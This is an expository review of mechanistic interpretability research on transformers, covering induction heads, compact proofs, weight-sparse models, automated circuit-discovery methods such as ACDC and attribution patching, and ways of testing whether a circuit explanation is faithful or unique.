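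Which algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. When Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed uniform attention into the normal kind, the trained networks switched rather sharply from Clock to Pizza. Some networks used other algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain those algorithms.

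*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are fundamentally the same algorithm, because both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. In the earlier example, frequency 14 alone narrows the answer to 17 and other numbers spaced roughly eight apart. Each other frequency narrows it to a different set, and only 17 belongs to all of them. This seems right as far as it goes, but whether Clock and Pizza count as the same algorithm then depends on how abstractly one describes them. To know what a particular neuron does, or on which inputs a damaged network would fail, one would still have to find out whether the network had learned Clock or Pizza.

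### Induction heads

Modular addition is an artificial task. The closest thing to a full explanation of a network trained on ordinary text is Elhage and colleagues' analysis of induction heads in their two-layer, attention-only models. Suppose a text mentions "Privet Drive" and, some sentences later, has "Privet" again, and treat each word as one token. The network predicts "Drive" in three steps:

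1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at every position attends to the position just before and copies its token. At "Drive", the residual stream now records that "Privet" came before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Privet" compares its query with the keys of all earlier positions. The keys contain the records from step 1, so the best match is "Drive".
3. The head copies the token it attends to into the output, which raises the logit of "Drive".

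The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It normally needs two layers, because the key at "Drive" has to contain information about another token. In these small models, a researcher can recognise an induction head from the weights alone, without running the network.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the much broader claim that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens. The evidence is strong for small attention-only models, which lost almost all of their in-context learning when the induction heads were removed. One-layer models normally lack both induction heads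 and this in-context learning, but they acquired both when the architecture was changed so that a key could mix in information from the previous token. Removing the heads did similar harm in small models with MLP layers, but the researchers considered this result only suggestive because in-context learning in those models could also come from attention and MLP layers working together.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its large models, of up to 13 billion parameters, but it shows that induction heads formed in the same early stretch of training in which most of the in-context learning appeared. The researchers acknowledge that both could result from something else, such as the model learning to combine heads across layers in general. They also found heads in a large model that copy random sequences, as induction heads do, but have other functions too. On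 a text in three languages, for instance, one of them attended to the word in an earlier language that should come next in translation. That makes the broader claim plausible, but the researchers could not work out from the weights how these heads do it.

Later evidence is still narrow. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all the induction heads reduced language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and greatly impaired one with 3 billion, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is causal evidence in larger models, but the task was to predict synthetic token sequences. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove mathematically that, for a modified transformer and a minimal task, training stays within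 a 19-dimensional subspace of parameter space. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head.

### Short proofs as a measure of understanding

Ablation results leave room for argument about how complete an explanation is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter standard, which is to use the explanation to prove that the model reaches a certain accuracy and see how short the proof is. Running a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but someone who understands the model should be able to skip most of that work.

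Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

A proof here is a calculation on the weights that gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation. If the explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the proof must assume that part behaves as badly as possible, whereas mean ablation assumes it behaves typically.

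| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing; runs all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | the separate paths through the model; order barely matters | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | also, attention rises with the size of the number | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. If the model is right on the sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on the sequences that mix these, so the proof doesn't have to run the model on the mixed sequences. This makes the proof about four million times shorter but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by five percentage points. The next reduction in length is much smaller and lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points, even with a technique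 for tightening the estimate. Without that technique, the guarantee is only 35%. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for models whose attention depended almost entirely on the size of the number, as the explanation says it does.

The guarantees weaken mainly because each approximation in a proof leaves a small error that looks like noise. In the real network these errors mostly do not build up, but the proof has to allow for the case where they do. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors do not build up. If so, even a correct explanation of a large network may not lead to a short proof, and the standard would be too strict to be of much use for such networks.

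A person also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) removes that step in principle, by giving a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the original model. A crosscoder is a second model that rewrites the activations of several layers as a sum of a few learned features. The recipe treats these features as if they acted separately, so its error grows with their interactions. For a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the error makes the guarantee vacuous for the whole network, but not for a single MLP layer. Penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training helps. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the model performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

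### Weight-sparse transformers

Another option is to train networks that are easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which makes it inefficient to spread one concept over many neurons.

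They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each task with everything else fixed at its average activation. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a single nonzero weight. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quote, and a second is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening quote, copies its type, and raises the logit of the matching mark. These steps are the entire mechanism, down to the individual weights. The circuit's main components have only 41 edges connecting them to the whole network,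 so Gao and colleagues hope that one could have found the circuit just by following the weights.

A circuit for closing nested lists is messier but led to a better test. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text to estimate the nesting depth, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause errors. The full model did start to fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

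On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on Python code. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, a sparser model is easier to explain but less capable. Larger models improve on both measures, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes that limit as a challenge. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translations between the two at every layer. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed which mark the dense model predicted, though they call these results preliminary.

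The main objection since then concerns the search for the smallest circuit. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (jacob_drori, 2026) replicated the main results but found that nodes in the extracted circuits can play different roles from those they play in the full model. A circuit can also behave very differently from the model on inputs slightly unlike those used in the search. Similar searches have found well-performing circuits in image networks with random weights. A small circuit that does the task is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though the objection only partly applies to the bracket prediction, which came true in the full model.

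In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited activations instead of weights. In their model, which writes children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability of "eat". The median across 15 other prompts was 12 neurons. However, these circuits keep all the attention heads, and each covers a single prompt.

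Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, came closer to Olah's old test of explaining every parameter. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when its removal matters, and checked the rule on new text. To pass, a rule had to capture at least three quarters of the weight's effect without applying to more than half of all positions. In two weight-sparse models, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

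## Automatic circuit search

Most models that people want to explain have dense weights, and researchers have to find the circuits inside them. Even counting only whole attention heads and MLP layers as parts, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, because the residual stream links each part to every later one. Wang and colleagues chose each of their patching experiments by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that several such studies had followed the same three steps. Researchers picked a behaviour, with prompts and a score to measure it, decided which units to treat as parts, and then patched until only the necessary parts and connections remained. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues wrote an algorithm for the third step because it takes the most time and requires the least judgement.

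### Removing one connection at a time

The algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each part it goes through the incoming connections one by one:

1. Replace what the connection carries with its value on the altered prompt, and leave the other remaining connections alone.
2. Run the model and compare its next-token probabilities with those of the full model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.
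3. If D has risen by less than a threshold τ, delete the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.

In symbols, connection e goes if

D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ,

where G is the full model and H is what remains of it so far. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

On the greater-than task, one run of the search kept 68 connections, all of which belong to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. That circuit has 262 connections in the version used for comparison. On the indirect-object task, one run kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

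Each test requires running the model, which Conmy and colleagues did on a batch of prompts. The indirect-object search took eight minutes on one data-centre GPU, but searches that split each head into its query, key and value and kept more of the network sometimes took hours. The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, and each run of a larger model takes more computation.

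ACDC's results depend on the metric and the threshold. ACDC never found the negative name movers when it used the logit difference in place of D, because removing a head that lowers the logit difference looks like an improvement. When it used D, it found them only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 connections that also included heads absent from the hand-made circuit.

ACDC can also miss components that duplicate each other's effect. Conmy and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If x and y are each 0 or 1, the output is 1 when at least one of them is 1. Suppose both are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. If ACDC tests x first, it deletes x, because y keeps the output at 1, and then has to keep y. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two inputs, and the order of testing determines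 which one.

### Attribution patching

A faster method estimates the effect of each swap without carrying it out. Let s be the score, for example the logit difference, and let an activation have the value z on the original prompt and z′ on the altered one. If s changes roughly in a straight line between the two values, then

change in s ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂s/∂z,

where the gradient ∂s/∂z is the slope of the score at the original activation. Two forward passes, one for each prompt, supply every z and z′. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, supplies every slope at once. Three passes thus replace thousands. Neel Nanda had proposed this approximation, called attribution patching, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to score every connection and keep the highest-scoring ones.

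The approximation works when the line is straight and can fail badly when it isn't. Take a made-up model in which the score depends on two parts, with activations a and b:

s = 2a + 5b / √(b² + 49).

The second term imitates layer normalisation. The model stores b in a vector whose other entry is 7, and divides b by the vector's length before using it. On the original prompt a = 1.5 and b = 24, so the length is 25 and s = 3 + 4.8 = 7.8. On the altered prompt a = 0.5 and b = 0.

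Swapping a lowers the score by 2, and swapping b lowers it by 4.8. For a, the slope is 2 and the estimate is −1 × 2 = −2, which is exact. For b, the slope at 24 is about 0.016, because the normalised value is close to its maximum and a slightly larger b would hardly change it. The estimate is −24 × 0.016, or about −0.38. Attribution patching therefore ranks b far below a, even though swapping b has the larger effect.

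Such errors are common in real models. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found a weak relationship between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the true effects. The method still recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend using it first to discard most of the network, then running ACDC on the rest.

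But agreement with a hand-found circuit is a weak test. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, measured the circuits' faithfulness instead. On sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet", where GPT-2 small must choose between "is" and "are", attribution patching produced completely unfaithful circuits at every size below 1,000 connections. This was partly because it scored the connection from the embedding to the first MLP layer too low, and little else works without that connection.

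### Integrated gradients and RelP

Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with an average of slopes along the way from the altered value to the original one:

change in s ≈ (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ_k slope at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1, …, m.

In the example, five steps put b at 4.8, 9.6, 14.4, 19.2 and 24. The slopes there are about 0.40, 0.15, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02. They average 0.13, so the estimate is −3.1. That is still short of −4.8, but it ranks b above a. Fifty steps would give −4.6.

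Moving each layer's activations separately in this way takes m steps per layer. Hanna and colleagues instead blend the embeddings of the two prompts, so one series of m steps covers every connection in the model. They use m = 5, so the method takes about five times as much compute as attribution patching. On all six of their tasks, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from attribution patching.

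Blending whole prompts also helps with the unit that has two spare inputs. Swapping only x or only y doesn't change the output, so even exact patching gives both a score of zero. Blending lowers x and y together, and the output starts to drop once their sum is below 1, so both receive some of the credit.

RelP, short for relevance patching, changes the slope instead of averaging it. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) adapted the method from an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. During the backward pass, it holds three quantities constant at their values on the original prompt: the divisor in layer normalisation, the attention weights, and the factor by which an activation function scales its input. Where the network multiplies two activations together, each gets half the credit. RelP needs the same three passes as attribution patching.

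With the length fixed at 25, the second term in the example becomes 5b/25, so the slope is 0.2 and the estimate is −24 × 0.2 = −4.8. This estimate is exact, but only because the altered value is zero. If b were 7 on the altered prompt, the true effect would be −1.3 and RelP would give −3.4. Integrated gradients gets closer to the true effect as the number of steps grows, whereas RelP's error is fixed for each pair of prompts.

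In real models that error is often small. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both three-pass methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences in eight models. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention were smaller. RelP also requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture. Arora and colleagues apply RelP to individual neurons as well.

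### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Each of these papers used its own tasks and scores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its four tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing two-digit arithmetic, answering simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small model trained to contain a known circuit.

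For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measures the faithfulness f of each. One of its two main scores is the average distance from perfect faithfulness,

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1,

where C_k is the circuit that contains a share k of the connections. Zero is best. The other score, the area under the faithfulness curve, rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the full model.

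| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, layer by layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

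Integrated gradients with blended prompts did best on average in 2025, but plain attribution patching scored better on the two Llama tasks in the table. Exact patching did poorly on Qwen, though Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also scores each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when thousands are removed at once.

These scores are little help in judging circuits small enough for a person to read. The integral weights all circuit sizes equally, so 90% of its range covers circuits with more than 10% of the model's connections, which is over 3,000 connections in GPT-2 small.

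Later entrants improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well in a competition on the benchmark, as did filtering out parts whose measured effect was unstable. In 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark.

### A search policy that transfers

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a neural network, called a policy, to do the pruning, then tested it on behaviours it had not been trained on. Integrated gradients first selects 3,000 candidate connections in GPT-2 small, and the policy works only with these. At each step it removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 of them, removes all those leaving one part of the model, or stops. One run of GPT-2 then measures the faithfulness of what remains, defined here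 as 1 − D/D₀, where D is the divergence with the remaining connections and D₀ is the divergence with every connection cut. The training reward rises as the policy removes connections, but includes a heavy penalty if faithfulness drops below a target.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours (four versions each of the indirect-object, greater-than and documentation tasks) and tested it on seven others. Without further training, it found a circuit of 628 connections for gendered pronouns, with a faithfulness of 0.997, and one of 1,175 connections for simple syllogisms, with a faithfulness of 0.826. Brief extra training on each new behaviour made every circuit smaller. The table gives the number of connections, with faithfulness in brackets. For ACDC and integrated gradients, the aim was the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9.

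| New behaviour | Policy as trained | Policy after extra training | ACDC | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 628 | 390 (0.99) | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 440 (0.94) | 163 (0.91) | 700 (0.92) |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 (0.96) | 103 (0.94) | 100 (0.91) |
| Simple syllogisms | 1,175 | 290 (0.92) | 108 (0.93) | 3,000 (0.90) |
| Opposite syllogisms | 779 | 700 (0.94) | 155 (0.92) | 2,000 (0.90) |
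| Capitals of countries | 753 | 650 (0.89) | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 (0.93) | 217 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.91) |

The best evidence for transfer is a comparison with policies trained from scratch on each new behaviour. Even after more than twice as much training on that behaviour, these policies produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger than those produced with transfer, so something about pruning in general had carried over.

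The policy is less impressive as a practical tool. ACDC found much smaller circuits for every behaviour except capitals, where it never reached the target. Running the policy takes about 2,500 passes per behaviour, against roughly 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC, but training it took about 600,000. On these figures, it would have to handle around a hundred behaviours before it used fewer passes in total than ACDC, and the extra training takes another 40,000 passes each time. The policy also depends on the initial selection. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it needed some 16,000 candidates.

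### What the algorithms leave undone

All of these algorithms return a list of parts and connections, usually with a score for each. People still choose the behaviour, the prompts and the units, and the choice of prompts can mislead them. For example, Rai and colleagues showed that a single circuit can blend two mechanisms and still score as faithful. The algorithms also don't describe what each part does. Conmy and colleagues left that step to people, but others have since begun to automate it with descriptions written by language models.

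An early use of ACDC shows how much work remains after the search. Chris Mathwin and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model continues with "he". The resulting graph ran from the name, through two attention heads in the middle layers, to the word "is", and from there to the end of the sentence. The MLP layer with the most incoming connections was at "is", which would be hard to guess from the grammar. They then had to check where the heads attend in the unaltered model and patch individual paths to confirm that the information took this route. Even then, they knew that the MLP layer at "is" mattered, but not what it computes from the name.

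## Testing whether a circuit is the right explanation

A search algorithm such as ACDC stops once it has a small circuit that does the task nearly as well as the full model. But another circuit might do just as well, and researchers who have found the right parts may still be wrong about what those parts do. Measuring faithfulness can't reveal either problem because it only compares the circuit's outputs with the full model's. Researchers have developed stricter tests, and some have also evaluated the tests themselves.

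### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to test the whole explanation, including its claims about what each part computes. Researchers write the explanation as a small diagram of steps and state which part of the network carries out each step. They then replace activations wherever the explanation implies that doing so makes no difference. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

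The paper's example is a network that reads three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results, while part C and the third number don't matter. This hypothesis allows A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) to be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's activation can be replaced with its activation on any input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes all such replacements at once, using inputs drawn at random from those the hypothesis allows.

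Suppose that A really checks the second number and B the first. The circuit is still perfectly faithful, because it contains every part that matters. But A's new activation reflects the 0 in (8, 0, 4), and if B's comes from (1, 9, 2), it reflects the 1. The network then answers no when it should answer yes, which exposes the mistake.

The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after the replacements, where 0% is the loss from shuffling the labels. Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The hypothesis specified three attention heads and what each one checks. Adding an account of how two of the heads get their information gave a score of 88%, adding one for only the remaining head gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. More specific explanations allow more replacements and so tend to score lower, so a high score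 means little if the explanation is vague.

The standard three-step account of induction heads did worse under this method, recovering only 35% of a two-layer, attention-only model's performance on text where induction is likely to help. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the induction head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, letting its queries and values use more of the first layer's output, and treating three first-layer heads as a special case. The standard account therefore captures the basic idea but is a poor description of what the model does on real text.

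A wrong explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. An explanation can also score too well if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit.

Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, later wrote that the paper's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research within months. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another researcher replied that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under the same test.

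### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a more general theory than causal scrubbing, which makes only replacements that should leave the answer unchanged. It also covers replacements that should change the answer in a predictable way. The theory treats an explanation as a high-level algorithm. If the explanation is right, intervening on a step of the algorithm should have the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Geiger and colleagues developed the theory's foundations in 2021 and 2022, building on work by Beckers and Halpern.

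In the three-number example, suppose the base input is (1, 0, 7), for which the answer is no, and the source input is (8, 0, 4). In the algorithm, we set the first check to its result on the source input, which is yes, and leave the rest unchanged. The algorithm now outputs yes. In the network, we copy A's activation from the source run into the base run. If A checks the first number, the network's output also changes to yes. If A instead checks the second number, which is 0 in both inputs, the output stays no, and the explanation has failed on this pair.

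The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of input pairs (b, s) for which

N(b; A ← s) = H(b; A ← s),

where N is the network, H is the algorithm, and A ← s means that the step takes its value from the source input s. Somebody still has to think of the algorithm and of where in the network to look for it, and a perfect score does not show that no other algorithm would score as well.

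### Networks with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, so it is hard to check whether a test picks out the right one. *Tracr* (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) gets around this by compiling a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so its circuit is known in advance. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in such a transformer are zero and none of its features overlap, so a method that works on it might not work on a trained network.

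Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance. Eighty-five of the circuits came from compiled programs, and one was a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They assigned each step of a circuit to particular parts of the transformer. During training, they used interchange interventions and penalised the transformer whenever its output differed from the circuit's.

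An earlier version of this training never intervened on the unassigned parts, so these could take over some of the computation while the transformer still passed every interchange test. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also swapping the activations of unassigned parts and penalising any change in the answer. More generally, a high IIA for the parts in a circuit does not show that the rest of the network does not affect the answer.

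On 16 of these transformers, ACDC was clearly better at finding the planted circuits (p ≈ 0.0004) than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons using circuits found by hand had not shown clearly whether ACDC was better. Integrated gradients was competitive with ACDC, but plain attribution patching did poorly, despite its earlier success at recovering circuits found by hand. Planted circuits are the better standard because they are known to be right. However, each of these transformers does only one small task, so the results provide little evidence about networks whose parts serve many behaviours at once.

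### Many explanations for one network

A network that nobody designed by hand may have no single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

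They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that never made a mistake. For each one, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. A network of this depth could compute XOR with 56 different combinations of AND, OR and NOT. They tested only two of these algorithms and found 159 mappings onto the neurons with perfect IIA, at least one for each.

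As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

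These counts probably overstate the problem. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit, so many of the 85 must overlap heavily. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and the two algorithms that fit the XOR network compute the answer in different ways and are not variants of a single wiring diagram.

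*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of why simplicity may not help in choosing between circuits. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit alone still gives the right output when the other is ablated, so the two one-unit circuits are perfectly faithful and equally small. Other interventions rule out both. If the input is 0 and A is set to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units as the only one that is always right.

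Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence determines its value uniquely. In this example, adding two interventions makes the circuit identifiable. In a large network, spare routes may operate on some inputs but not others, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate them.

### Random networks as a control

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The interpretability equivalent is to analyse a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper reviews reports that nearly every kind of method has produced plausible findings in such networks: maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier,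 probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction.

Its own experiments trained probes on BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes on any layer predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but not significantly better than probes trained on copies of BERT with random weights. For labeling parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of this information is already present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. When a probe does no better on BERT than on the random copies, its accuracy is no evidence that BERT's layers computed the information, though this doesn't mean that BERT lacks it.

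The proposed remedy is an ordinary significance test. Researchers apply the same method to B randomised networks and count the number n on which it scores at least as well as on the real one. Then

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Besides randomising the whole network, researchers can shuffle the labels, randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained version of the model. Each choice rules out a different explanation of the result.

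Passing this test shows only that a method has picked up something the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also recommends that researchers state which interventions' effects an explanation should predict, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. It recommends repeating the analysis with different data, random seeds and interventions, and reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

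*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied formal tests to six circuits from the literature. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits hardly affected how well they approximated the model.

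### One circuit, several mechanisms

The choice of prompts raises a separate problem, because a search averages over all of them and returns one circuit even if the model handles some of them differently. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box. They searched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for circuits with 5% of the model's connections and measured faithfulness on each task.

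| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit fails on entity-binding prompts and the entity-binding circuit fails on addition prompts, so the model evidently uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the search on mixed prompts returned a single circuit that scores at least as well as each of them. About 28% of its connections appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect that the circuit combines two mechanisms.

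The same may happen within one task, as the seven pairs of indirect-object versions in GPT-2 small suggested. Those pairs were part of a comparison of 136 pairs across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit worked on the other version. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, a circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

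To address this, they compute attribution scores for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and search for a circuit in each cluster. The clustering separated different tasks perfectly. It also mostly separated the two versions in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, and in four of these pairs the resulting circuits clearly specialized in different versions. For the other 129 pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. The method therefore finds large differences in mechanism but does not reliably find subtle ones.

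### Several circuits, one mechanism

Makou and colleagues found the opposite problem. They tested whether models could continue a repeated sequence, such as by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three ACDC searches per condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits.

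In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits came from the search used to find them rather than from specialisation by band. Two circuits from the same band shared on average only 39% of the connections that appeared in either, compared with 37% for two circuits from different bands.

Several tests suggested that the circuits all carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions, then added those found in only one band's circuit. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In every model except the smallest, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's performance. The researchers also copied residual-stream activations from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output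 followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one.

Such tests might be too weak to detect a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and that table lookup relied on MLP layers. The circuits found for the two rules in these six models shared only 21% of their connections, while circuits from repeated searches on the same rule shared 79%. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

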